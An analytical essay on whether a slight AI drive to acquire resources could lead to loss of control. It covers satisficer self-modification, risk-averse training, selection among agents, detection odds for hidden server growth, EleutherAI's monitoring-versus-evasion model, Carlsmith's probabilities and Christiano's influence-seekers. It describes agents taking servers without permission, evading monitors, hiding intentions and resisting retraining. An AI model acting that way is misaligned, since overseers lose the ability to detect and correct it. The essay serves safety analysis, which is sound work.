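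In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) argued that a satisficer might not stay safe if it can rewrite itself. On average, a maximiser achieves at least as much of a goal as a satisficer does. If the satisficer's own plan is complicated and rewriting itself is easy, it can reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser.

A reader gave the example of a satisficer that will settle for an expected 9 paperclips and enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers 9, and then 10 if it turns down the 9. The satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss it can expect only 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for 10, so it can expect 9. The satisficer can therefore reach its target only by becoming a maximiser, or at least by committing in advance to act like one.

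The argument depends on how the agent measures success. An agent that cares only whether its expected total reaches 9 paperclips would accept a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹, because the expected total is 10. If the agent instead treats every outcome with 9 or more paperclips as equally good, it would reject that gamble and make 9. This second agent already maximises a value with a ceiling, so it gains nothing by rewriting itself. Armstrong agreed that only the first kind would turn into a maximiser, and considered the rest of the dispute to be about words.

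A ceiling doesn't guarantee modest behaviour, though. An agent that is 99.9 per cent sure it has finished can still gain up to 0.001 by checking again, and might collect a great many servers to do so if there were no penalty for using them. But if it lost even 0.0001 for each extra server, it would never use more than ten. Another of Armstrong's readers pointed out that a satisficer could build a maximising helper and leave it running after reaching its own target.

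*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes an agent that tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target instead of maximizing it. Overshooting the target is also a failure, so an agent with a target of 1,000 servers would have a reason to return twenty if it had 1,020.

Young, writing on LessWrong, objects that no empirical evidence so far shows agents becoming maximisers to reduce uncertainty, and that models trained to be helpful stop without trouble. This is reassuring for tasks an agent can finish, but a satisficer that can't reach its target has no reason to stop. Many of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had impossible tasks, and a modest target would not have helped if they still couldn't reach it.

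### Prohibitions and aversion to risk

Developers could also forbid certain actions outright, which differs from attaching a large penalty to them. If the agent in the weighted example loses 10 for taking servers without permission, a drive that values resources in proportion to their quantity outweighs the penalty above 10,000 units. If the agent never considers unauthorised actions, no quantity of resources can change its choice. Marklund and colleagues draw a similar contrast between objectives that judge outcomes and those that judge actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate what people do. Judging outcomes, however, lets developers ask for things they don't know how to do themselves, such as curing a disease.

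A prohibition also has to cover the right actions, and the system has to obey it under pressure. Marklund and colleagues point out that designers can usually rule out a failure once they have identified it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. And training may not make a system obey a prohibition every time. Mythos 5, for example, sometimes attacked despite an explicit instruction not to.

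More recently, Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley and a co-author, recommends training AI systems so that each additional unit of resources is worth less to them than the last, whatever their final goals are. Such a system would prefer a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it turned out to be misaligned, people might be able to pay it not to rebel. Forethought suggests the payments could be as low as about 10 cents a day.

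Suppose an agent has an even chance of seizing a million units of resources and gets nothing if it fails. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, people have to offer it more than 500,000 units to make cooperation more attractive. If its drive is logarithmic, about 1,000 units are enough. The advantage of a logarithmic drive shrinks as success becomes more certain. The logarithmic agent wants about 250,000 units at a 90 per cent chance of success and about 870,000 at 99 per cent.

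Risk aversion is therefore most useful before a system is confident of winning. It also does little to stop a system from pursuing small, safe gains, because an agent that prefers $40 for certain would also take twenty servers that nobody is likely to miss. And the training might not last. According to a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, the paper discusses the possibility that AI systems will reason their way out of risk aversion.

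### Would a slight regard for people count as much?

If a drive with a weight of one in a thousand can have large effects, an equally weighted concern for people might too. This objection matters because a system trained on human text and human approval could easily acquire such a concern. Nate Soares argued about it in two long exchanges with Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback.

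Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Soares argues that such an AI would use the energy in living things and in the sun for its own purposes, and would have a further reason to remove people because they might build a rival superintelligence. He thinks making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts after it becomes highly capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

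Christiano replied that sparing people would take very few of an AI's resources. He guessed that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, and that keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. Even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than such a small gain. People would spend more than a trillionth of their wealth, about $100 a year for all of humanity, on many causes they barely care about. Christiano still thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions, most likely because AI systems at war with one another needed to grow quickly or seize resources.

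They continued under another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano argued that humans care a little about the wishes of creatures too weak to threaten them, although evolution did not specifically select for this. He said AI systems are trained where kindness to people is useful, and they imitate people who are kind. An agent with many varied preferences is also more likely to have a kind one, and training puts almost no pressure on it to lose a preference that takes so little to satisfy.

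Soares replied that an AI could care about weaker beings in many ways, most of which would not give people what they want. It might grant careless wishes that ruin the people who make them, or prefer to replace people with something it likes better. He suspected that humans who met young aliens would teach them friendship rather than give them what they asked for. Christiano answered that people who want to help usually notice when the recipients hate it, and that an AI wouldn't need a perfect theory of human wishes to avoid killing everyone. Soares moved slightly towards the view that a misaligned AI might keep people alive but alter them.

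Christiano's argument about how much an agent gives up by sparing people is the stronger one, with one qualification. Suppose the agent in the weighted example values each unit at 0.001 and sparing people at 0.002. If sparing them means giving up one unit, it will spare them whether it can reach a thousand units or a trillion. But if sparing them delays all its expansion, it loses a share of everything within reach. If that share is one billionth, the loss exceeds the value it places on sparing people once it can reach more than two billion units.

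A drive to expand has some advantages over a regard for people. Resources are useful for many other goals, so an agent can have several reasons to expand, while its regard for people may be its only reason to treat them well. Resources can also help an agent gain more resources. "More servers" is a simpler target than "what is good for people", so there are fewer ways to get it slightly wrong. But developers deliberately train for consideration and against unauthorised expansion, so the regard for people may start much stronger.

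The largest difference concerns control. An agent may give up one unit of resources by leaving people alive, but by leaving them able to stop it, it could lose everything they would refuse to give it. If that is a million units, an agent that values resources in proportion to their amount would value them at 1,000, far more than a regard for people worth 0.002. Such an agent might take good care of people while refusing to let them switch it off. Its regard for people would protect their control only if it included their right to refuse and either outweighed the 1,000 or acted as a prohibition that no amount of resources could override.

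## Selection among many AI systems

A drive too weak to outweigh an agent's other goals can still become common if agents with it spread faster than agents without it. Premise 4 could then hold for a population even though the drive is weak in every system. Suppose a supplier sells several versions of the server agent to thousands of companies, and some versions keep slightly larger reserves than others. If companies tend to renew those versions, the average reserve rises every year without any agent changing its behaviour.

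### Three conditions

Selection is the process by which variants that persist or spread more become a larger share of a population. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for it. Members of the population must differ from one another (variation), new members must resemble the ones they derive from (inheritance), and some variants must spread faster because of how they differ (differential spread). The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, point out that nothing here depends on genes or living things. For AI, the conditions mean different things depending on what the population consists of:

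| Population | Variation | Inheritance | Differential spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Developers use different data and rewards | New models reuse earlier data, methods and sometimes weights | Customers adopt some models more than others |
| Copies of one model | None at first | Exact | None until the copies differ |
| Agents built on models | Instructions, memories, tools and further training differ | People and agents reuse what worked | Companies run more of the agents that do well |

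Digital copying is so accurate that fresh copies of one model have no differences for selection to act on. Boudry and Friederich note that it is unclear whether variation among AI systems would come from copying errors or from designers. For agents, a more likely source of variation is what accumulates after copying, such as notes an agent keeps for later.

Behaviour can also pass between agents that are already running. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face learned methods from one another's messages without copying themselves. Boudry and Friederich call this horizontal transmission, and argue that it weakens natural selection by mixing lines of descent. A habit of expanding could still spread faster this way than through agents copying themselves.

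### One in a million

Let r be the number of agents with the drive divided by the number without it. Let s be the extra growth the drive gives them per cycle, where a cycle is one round of copying and replacement. After n cycles, the ratio is

r × (1 + s)ⁿ

and the two groups are equal when this reaches 1. If the variant starts as one in a million and grows 1 per cent faster than the rest, that takes about 1,390 cycles. At 10 per cent it takes about 145. The whole population may be growing or shrinking meanwhile, since only the difference in growth matters. How long the variant needs in practice depends on the length of a cycle:

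| Length of a cycle | 1% faster | 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| A month | 116 years | 12 years |
| A day | 3.8 years | 5 months |
| An hour | 58 days | 6 days |

For the first half of the 1,390 cycles, the variant makes up less than 0.1 per cent of the population. An auditor who inspected 100 random agents during that time would have less than a 10 per cent chance of picking any with the drive. The variant takes about 930 cycles to reach 1 per cent, but only another 460 to reach half.

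Removing more than roughly 1 per cent of the variant in every cycle reverses this. If people remove 2 per cent, the ratio changes by a factor of 1.01 × 0.98, or 0.9898, per cycle, so it halves about every 68 cycles. But if the variant grows 10 per cent faster, removing 2 per cent only delays equality from 145 cycles to about 184, and people would have to remove more than 9 per cent per cycle to stop it.

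Unlike a routine review that takes back part of every agent's surplus, this removal works only if people can tell which agents have the drive. Shutting down 2 per cent of all agents at random does not change the variant's share. If the test also wrongly removes 1 per cent of the ordinary agents, the ratio of variant to ordinary agents falls by only 0.02 per cent per cycle. If premise 2 is right and the signs of the drive fade until people catch only 0.5 per cent of the variant, the variant starts to spread again.

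The arithmetic also leaves out luck. In a population of a million, a variant that starts at one in a million is a single agent, which may disappear before it leaves any copies. If the population is steady and the number of copies each agent leaves varies at random, a standard result in population genetics is that a variant with a 1 per cent advantage has about a 2 per cent chance of becoming established. With a 10 per cent advantage, the chance is about 18 per cent. A variant that a developer ships in an update avoids this problem because it starts with thousands of copies.

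A more serious difficulty is that the advantage has to last. Developers now replace their models within months, so even with a daily cycle, a 1 per cent advantage would need to survive several generations. It must also be a net advantage. An agent that spreads 1 per cent faster because of its drive, but 3 per cent slower because it runs up a larger bill, will decline.

### Hinton's two chatbots

Geoffrey Hinton described a contest of this kind in June 2024. He said the industry already builds self-preservation into chatbots so that they can cope with problems such as data centre disruptions (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). "As soon as they've got self-interest, you'll get evolution kicking in," he said. He then imagined two chatbots and said "the slightly more self-interested one will grab more data centers" because it knows that they can make it smarter.

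Two weeks earlier, Hinton had given a version with only one system, recorded in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024). In it, an AI learns that gaining control helps it do what its users want, and it may eventually see that it could serve them best by controlling everything. Hinton said that if it ever became "a little bit more interested in itself" than in people, that would be the end of us. This AI can already take control before its self-interest matters, whereas in the version with two chatbots, self-interest puts one of them ahead.

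Hinton's contest differs from the arithmetic above because the winner's advantage grows. Suppose the two chatbots start with equal computing power and the first gains 1 per cent on the second per cycle. If that rate stays constant, the first has eight times as much computing power as the second after about 210 cycles. If the rate instead grows in proportion to its lead, reaching 2 per cent per cycle once it has twice as much, this takes about 90 cycles. Hinton made a similar argument in his 2024 Romanes Lecture at Oxford, according to Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*. He said that the superintelligence that can grab the most resources will be the smartest, and that competition will reward the most aggressive.

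The thought experiment supposes that chatbots can get data centres for themselves. At present, companies allocate data centres largely according to what they expect to earn, so a self-interested chatbot would have to bring in more money, persuade somebody, or take computing power without permission. The feedback may also be weaker than Hinton implies if each additional data centre improves a system less than the one before. A slight difference in self-interest decides the contest only if the chatbots are otherwise well matched, because a less self-interested rival with a much better product would probably get the data centres.

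### Hendrycks and Bostrom on evolution

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, developed the evolutionary argument at length in 2023. Boudry and Friederich, his critics, commend him for starting from a rigorous definition of natural selection. His argument runs as follows:

1. There will be many different AI agents, because companies, armies and individuals want them for different purposes.
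2. New agents will resemble successful earlier ones, because developers adapt or imitate what worked.
3. Some agents will spread more than others, so all three of Lewontin's conditions will hold.
4. Competition will push people to adopt the most effective agents and to supervise them less.
5. Under these pressures, agents with selfish traits will tend to spread furthest.
6. Once such agents are more capable than people, people could lose control of their future.

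Hendrycks defends the fifth step with examples of agents that can spread without wanting to. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "never break the law", and will sometimes do better for its owner. An agent built into a company's daily operations is harder to switch off than one that stands apart, so it is more likely to still be running next year.

He also asks whether the mechanisms that produce cooperation in nature would protect people. Animals and humans often help those who can return the favour, but very capable AI systems might get little from us in return. Many animals help their relatives, and AI systems that did so would favour one another.

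In this argument, "selfish" covers any behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. An AI that takes over somebody's job can therefore count as selfish, even if the company wanted this and can reverse it. This broad meaning makes the fifth step easier to accept but weakens the sixth, because many agents that are selfish in this sense would not resist correction.

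Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* makes a more general argument. It imagines a future where minds can copy themselves. Some spend part of their resources on things people value, such as friendship, play and art, while others spend everything on whatever helps them compete. Without some control, the second kind could gradually displace the first, even if evolution kept producing complex, intelligent beings. The same reasoning applies to expansion. If nearly all minds are content with what they have and a few put all their resources into making copies, those few and their copies will eventually be the majority.

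Bostrom thought that lasting control over evolution would require a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It might be a world government or a superintelligent machine, and it could change the rules so that the traits people value were no longer a disadvantage. He may be right about evolution on the largest scale and over very long periods, but a company or a regulator can also change the rules within its own reach, as the arithmetic of removal shows, provided that the variant it removes cannot grow somewhere else.

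### Dogs and their breeders

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, since dogs differ, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more offspring than others. Yet breeders made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. They argue that Hendrycks uses the minimal definition of selection to show that AI systems will evolve, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the traits.

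They therefore think domestication is a better comparison than evolution in the wild. People decided which models to build, release and withdraw, whereas GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making slightly altered copies of itself. People are also likely to reject systems that seem deceitful or hungry for power. Hinton appears to want more of this human control. CEO Interviews reports his view that people should practise "intelligent design" of these beings rather than leave it to economic competition.

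Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated AI systems aren't necessarily safe. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control over which ones it copied. If AI systems are selected as domesticated animals are, safety depends on whether the people selecting them want the right traits and can recognise those traits.

Hendrycks doubts that breeders of AI systems could recognise the drives they want to remove. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because people with aggressive tendencies restrain themselves when they would be caught and pass the tendencies on. Breeders of AI systems would similarly remove only the drives they could see. In a small example, Charles Ofria's simulated organisms evolved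 to replicate slowly in his test and quickly outside it.

Boudry and Friederich respond that an AI would hide its selfishness from its breeders only if it was already selfish, so the objection may be circular. They add that the process would count as Darwinian only if selfishness built up over many generations without the designers ever reacting effectively, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this.

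The circularity objection applies to Hendrycks, who uses selection to explain where selfishness comes from. It is much weaker against the five-premise argument, which starts with a slight drive (premise 1), perhaps from a badly chosen reward, and needs selection only to spread it. The second objection is stronger, because as a drive spreads from one agent in a million to half the population, people get more and more chances to notice it, and even a mild reaction while it is still rare can reverse the trend.

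### What competition between companies rewards

Companies that select AI systems also compete with each other, so a company might prefer a cautious agent but still sell a bolder one for fear of losing customers. Fortune (2026) quotes Hinton on this temptation. He said that if he had stock options and wanted to get to a trillion dollars quickly, he "would double down and just build a huge computer". If he cared about humanity's future, he might instead make many different bets in the hope of developing better beings.

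Competition doesn't always make technology more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich give the example of airlines, which compete partly on safety because passengers care about it. After the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards. Regulators and liability laws helped make safety profitable in both industries.

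They concede two differences. AI has so many uses that regulators can't list the ways it might fail, as they can list the ways a reactor might lose its coolant. And engineers understand aircraft far better than they understand large neural networks. They reply that breeders' selection wasn't blind, even though for most of history breeders knew nothing of the molecules behind inheritance, and experiments sometimes went wrong, as when a potato variety turned out poisonous.

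But customers and regulators can reward only the safety they can observe. They find out that a potato is poisonous when somebody falls ill, and that an airline is unsafe when a plane crashes. An AI that acquires twenty spare servers causes no such obvious harm, so the historical examples are less reassuring about a slight drive to expand than about conspicuous faults.

Selection among AI systems resembles deliberate breeding less than what Charles Darwin called unconscious selection, in which people favour certain animals without intending to change the breed. Suppose a supplier of server agents loses 5 per cent of its customers each year because of outages. A rival whose agents keep larger reserves has fewer outages and loses only 4 per cent. The rival's share grows by about 1 per cent a year relative to the first supplier's, although its customers wanted reliability and never thought about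 reserves. If customers cared more about their bills than about outages, the same market would favour smaller reserves.

If the suppliers differed in no other way, customer choice would take about two centuries to raise the rival's market share from a tenth to half. Imitation could be much faster, since the first supplier might notice the rival's record and copy its larger reserves in the next release. It could also match the rival's reliability in another way, such as by improving its forecasts, without changing its reserves.

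### Systems that keep their goals

Boudry and Friederich suggest that natural selection may matter less as AI advances. They ask why superintelligent systems would submit to a blind, clumsy process when they could design their own successors. The thesis of instrumental convergence, which some philosophers dispute, predicts that such systems would also want to keep their present goals. If so, they would make sure their copies had the same goals, and new variants would hardly ever appear.

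This could slow selection enormously. Suppose a million agents each make one copy per cycle, and only one copy in a billion gains a drive to expand. Such an agent appears about once in 1,000 cycles. If the drive gives a 1 per cent advantage, only about one in fifty of these agents becomes established, so it would take about 50,000 cycles on average for one to do so, or 137 years at one cycle a day.

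However, keeping goals unchanged only prevents new variants from arising. If a few agents already have the drive to expand when goals become fixed, they will pass it on unchanged, and their share will still grow. Agents that resist changes to their goals may also resist retraining by humans, so a company that tried to remove the drive could lose its main means of correction.

Agents without a drive to expand might also expand in response to those with one. An agent whose only goal is to finish jobs on time could foresee that expansionist rivals would leave it short of servers, and expand at the same rate to protect its work. The drive would then bring no advantage, and selection for it would stop. The agents would keep their original goals, but people would face an entire population of expanding agents.

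### When copying slips from the breeders' hands

Biologists usually count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich note that house cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, they would "go feral". Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that a population of such systems competing for money and computing power would be a grave danger.

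Copying alone would not be enough for AI systems to evolve. Most computer viruses spread without supervision but don't evolve, because they have no source of variation. A feral AI that made only perfect copies wouldn't evolve either, but one that could retrain its copies or rewrite their instructions would create variation. A feral AI would also need computers to run on and a way to pay for or take them. Models can already copy themselves in tests when researchers ask them to, but keeping a growing population running against the wishes of the computers' owners is much harder.

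A company could also lose control over copying gradually. It might let its server agent start extra copies of itself when demand rises, within a fixed budget. The company would still control the number of copies, but the agent would choose which instructions and memories to pass on. If the agent favoured the copies with the fewest outages, it could select for large reserves, much as the customers did, but each round of selection would take hours instead of years.

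Developers who publish a model's weights give up control in another way, because they can't recall the copies. People still choose which versions to run, so the models are still domesticated, but by thousands of breeders with different aims. This makes a variant harder to remove, because if people remove it from half the population, it can go on growing 1 per cent faster than other variants in the other half.

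AI systems might also take over the design of their successors. Boudry and Friederich see no reason to think this would be any blinder than human breeding, and they are probably right. But an AI with a slight drive to expand might prefer successors that shared it, and could then deliberately strengthen the drive in much larger steps than 1 per cent. People could still reject a successor as long as they decided which one to run, but they might have only the AI's own tests to base that decision on.

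## From unnoticed growth to loss of control

Hidden growth leads to loss of control only if it becomes irreversible before people act (premise 5). Whether it does depends on how fast the growth is, how soon people notice it and how long they then need to stop it.

### Ten doublings

Suppose a version of the server agent works for a cloud provider with 40,000 servers. It holds 20 of them without authorisation, and this surplus doubles every month. After ten months the surplus is 20,480 servers, just over half of the total. Suppose also that the provider can no longer take them back at that point. Most of the growth comes late, so after five months the surplus is still only 640 servers, or 1.6 per cent of the total.

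If the provider has a 20 per cent chance of discovering the surplus each month, the chance that it notices nothing for ten months is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. With a monthly chance of 2 per cent, it is about 82 per cent. The doubling time matters just as much:

| Surplus doubles every | Time to grow a thousandfold | Unnoticed, 20% chance a month | Unnoticed, 2% chance a month |
|---|---|---|---|
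| Week | 10 weeks | 60% | 95% |
| Month | 10 months | 11% | 82% |
| Three months | 2.5 years | 0.1% | 55% |
| Year | 10 years | Almost 0 | 9% |

In practice the chance of discovery would rise with the surplus. If the monthly chance starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles whenever the surplus does, it reaches 51 per cent in the tenth month. The provider then has about a 72 per cent chance of discovering the surplus within the ten months, but only a 12 per cent chance of discovering it in the first seven.

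Late discovery is a problem because acting on it takes time. The provider may have to find out what is running on the servers, move customers' work elsewhere and decide who can order a shutdown. If this takes three months, the provider has to discover the growth in the first seven months to stop it in time. Its chance of doing so falls from 72 to 12 per cent. With a constant 20 per cent chance of discovery, the same delay would lower it only from 89 to 79 per cent.

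If the provider cannot take the servers back, it cannot stop the growth, however good its monitors are. An ineffective response is nearly as bad. OpenAI repaired the software store, but new agents got around the repairs.

In *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the same race for AI as a whole. Russell says the loss of control follows a transition that is much harder to perceive, when the time left becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. If the cloud provider needs a year to develop a way of taking servers back, it has already lost the race on the first day, when the surplus is 20 machines. Russell adds that most people he talks to think this earlier transition has happened, but this is only opinion, since nobody knows either length of time.

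*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even if AI is improving faster than people's means of controlling it, those means may still be adequate. For example, a provider that could safely cut the power to any of its servers would keep control even if the agent improved faster than the monitors.

### EleutherAI's model of monitoring and evasion

The example fixes the chances of discovery in advance, but AI systems can change those chances by helping to build monitors or to evade them. *Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026), by the research group EleutherAI, includes both effects in equations that describe the AI labour used to build new AI. Cooperative labour helps people oversee and correct the next systems, while uncooperative labour makes them harder to oversee and passes on the same tendency. In the central case, uncooperative labour starts at 5 per cent of the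 total. It can grow both by propagating itself and through leakage, in which cooperative labour accidentally produces uncooperative systems.

The share of uncooperative behaviour that people observe is

O = m / (m + e)

Humans and cooperative AI build up monitoring coverage, m, while e covers everything that makes misbehaviour hard to see. Uncooperative AI adds to e by working on evasion. Growth also adds to e, because an autonomous research organisation is harder to check than an assistant with a few well-defined tasks, even if nobody is hiding anything. EleutherAI calls this second source passive opacity.

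The observed share rises if m grows by a larger factor than e, and falls if m grows by a smaller one. As a simplified case, suppose human labour has become negligible, and a fully cooperative workforce would produce one unit of monitoring for each unit of passive opacity. People then observe half of any misbehaviour. If a quarter of the workforce turns uncooperative and is as productive at evasion as it would have been at monitoring, m falls to 0.75, e rises to 1.25, and people observe 37.5 per cent. Four-fifths of e is still passive opacity, which involves no deceit.

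In EleutherAI's equations, observing misbehaviour limits uncooperative labour only once people fix the problems they find. With the central estimates, the share of uncooperative labour settles at about 25 per cent, well above the 10 per cent that EleutherAI treats, somewhat arbitrarily, as the threshold of high risk. Tripling investment in monitoring would keep the share below 10 per cent, and so would fixing known problems six times as fast. But even extremely fast fixes would leave it at about 8 per cent, because people can't fix problems they haven't observed.

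The result is also very sensitive to small advantages. According to *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, a companion post, uncooperative labour takes over completely if it propagates itself only 3 to 4 per cent more effectively than in the central case. The advantage compounds, as it does when a slightly faster-spreading variant takes over a population.

The rate of misbehaviour that developers find in audits is the uncooperative share multiplied by O. If the share doubled from 5 to 10 per cent while O halved from 50 to 25 per cent, audits would find misbehaviour in 2.5 per cent of cases both before and after. EleutherAI found that the two changes rarely cancel out like this, because uncooperative systems need time in operation to develop new ways to evade monitors. Observed misbehaviour therefore usually rises when actual misbehaviour does, though by less.

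In EleutherAI's simulations, 35 per cent of futures end well. That share rises to 60 per cent if observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI first contributes as much as humans to AI development, and falls to 29 per cent if it is higher. Early measurements are therefore informative, but they can't guarantee safety. For every good future, EleutherAI found a bad one in which observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good one's indefinitely.

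Sudden failures may be easier to notice than gradual ones. EleutherAI simulated the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a new system abruptly becomes hostile to its developers, and found that observed misbehaviour rose clearly before the system became better at hiding it. A gradual path to the same outcome produced no clear rise, but that simulation assumed that people observed only about 7 per cent of misbehaviour at the start, which EleutherAI considers implausibly low.

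The equations are more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting a figure such as 25 per cent. They treat all misbehaviour as self-propagating, which EleutherAI says is not true today. If only a tenth were self-propagating, uncooperative labour would end up at around 1.5 per cent. The equations also assume nobody changes policy when the readings get worse, so they leave out the reaction that premise 5 is about.

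### Carlsmith's probabilities

In Carlsmith's six-premise argument, the step from serious harm to loss of control is a separate premise with its own probability. The last column below shows the running product of the probabilities.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier ones | All so far |
|---|---|---|
| It is feasible to build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
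| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Avoiding unintended power-seeking is much harder than building systems that merely look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This scales until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

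Carlsmith calls these estimates unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent.

The fifth row is closest to premise 5. A trillion dollars is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith thought that even after a disaster on that scale, people would more likely than not keep or regain control. A serious incident could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. A system that seeks power may also fail to get it. Chip factories cost billions and are hard to hide, and a system that outperforms any individual may still lose to a large organisation with its own AI.

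These responses could fail if AI improves too quickly. Carlsmith also describes how people could discover the problem too late. By then, a system might have made so many backup copies that removing them all would require an extreme measure, such as shutting down the internet or destroying every existing computer, and people might be unwilling to take it.

His 40 per cent does not apply directly to the cloud provider, which might see no serious damage to warn it. But an agent that has done no damage may also be far from able to resist a determined attempt to stop it.

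### Systems that people cannot do without

Paul Christiano argues that control becomes hard to recover because people depend on the systems they would need to stop. His essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, like those of some companies and corrupt officials. Training could favour an AI system with such a pattern, because the system could gain influence by performing well in training. If developers then gave more responsibility to systems that seemed helpful and straightforward, they would be rewarding them for seeming that way.

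At first, influence-seeking systems would mostly make themselves useful and look harmless. They might earn money for their owners or give sensible policy advice so that people consulted them more often. People could suppress them only by understanding something the systems did not. Once the systems could outthink their overseers, people would need automated overseers, which might themselves begin to seek influence. If people dealt promptly with every small failure, they might never see a medium-sized one that would prompt a larger response.

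Eventually society might depend on so many of these systems that it couldn't recover if they failed together. The systems would then no longer need to please institutions that might not survive. Christiano thought control would probably be lost during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few failures could set off many more. It could also be lost without violence. Military leaders might give an order, see nothing happen, and discover that their attempts to respond depend on the same automated systems.

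The number of servers may therefore be a poor measure of how close the cloud provider is to losing control. It could lose control at 5 per cent if those servers ran the systems that staff used to issue commands, but keep control at 60 per cent if the servers did nothing important and staff could switch them off.

Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. He wrote that one reason for hope is that training changes systems gradually, so they might learn to do roughly the right thing before they were sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to help them. He also acknowledged that any precise vision of catastrophe is very unlikely to be correct. The dependence he describes is easier to believe than the exact sequence of events, and it doesn't require every system to seek influence, because even an honest system is hard to switch off if nobody can replace it.

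### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the inference that a highly capable AI would also be very powerful. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a passage in which they separate "intelligence" into capability and power, and argue that vague talk of superintelligence has clouded people's reasoning. The server agent could become brilliant at scheduling jobs and still control only the machines its account permits. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so an AI can't overcome them by improving its own design.

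They also expect AI to change society slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their essay of the same name, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from its use in products and its spread through society. Even very useful technology can spread slowly. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment. Slow adoption would give people more time to notice a drive to expand. If the cloud provider's surplus doubled every year instead of every month, even the poor monitor, with a 2 per cent chance of detecting it each month, would miss it only 9 per cent of the time.

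Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can control AI systems without first aligning them, and that doing so does not seem particularly hard. They also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If so, it would be harder for a system to persuade people to let it exceed its limits.

In May 2026, three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, the journalist Derek Thompson observed that economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent, which is evidence for slow change. But figures for a whole economy are weak evidence about adoption inside AI companies. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for a single set of tests, and the labour in EleutherAI's equations could grow quickly even if hospitals took decades to change. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that external bottlenecks slow the building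 of powerful AI as well as its use.

Another reply is that people may hand over power that no AI could have seized. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that Narayanan himself seems to expect AI to take over most of the decisions an executive such as Tim Cook makes. Institutions are fairly good at stopping anyone from seizing power, but they also promote whoever does useful work. Christiano's influence-seekers would gain most of their early power this way, with the approval of the people who later had to restrain them.

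How much institutions help also depends on whether they must notice a problem before they can act. A spending cap works even if nobody has noticed a problem, but an investigation or a lawsuit begins only when somebody suspects one. Institutions also provide several layers of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* observes that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. The cloud provider's engineers might lose control of how the agent allocates servers, but their managers could still cancel the whole service, and a regulator could still close the provider.

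These points make premises 4 and 5 less likely where people adopt AI slowly and keep effective limits on it. They don't refute the premises, because competition may lead companies to remove the limits. Narayanan and Kapoor present their view as both a prediction and a prescription, and accept that parts of it may eventually need revising.

### Would a slight drive be worth hiding?

The two halves of the argument can conflict. Hiding takes effort and adds an offence if people discover it, so an agent that cares only slightly about extra servers has little reason to hide. If investigators found that an agent had forged records for years, they should conclude that it probably wanted something badly. But premise 4 explains how a slight tendency becomes dangerous, and that explanation isn't needed if the drive was already strong. Carlsmith likewise notes that an AI will pretend to be aligned only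 if it has particular incentives. For example, it must care about what happens after its release and expect to gain enough from pretending.

A drive can, however, be slight at small stakes and strong at large ones, as with the agent that valued 10 extra units at 0.01 and a million at 1,000. Suppose this agent loses 0.5 in value by hiding its intentions, about half the value of its task. It wouldn't hide them to gain 10 units, but it would for a better than one in 2,000 chance of gaining a million. An agent whose drive grew with the logarithm of its resources would value the million at only 0.014, so it wouldn't hide its intentions even if the gain were certain. An agent with a slight drive would therefore deliberately hide its intentions only if it looked far ahead, expected a very large opportunity and kept wanting more.

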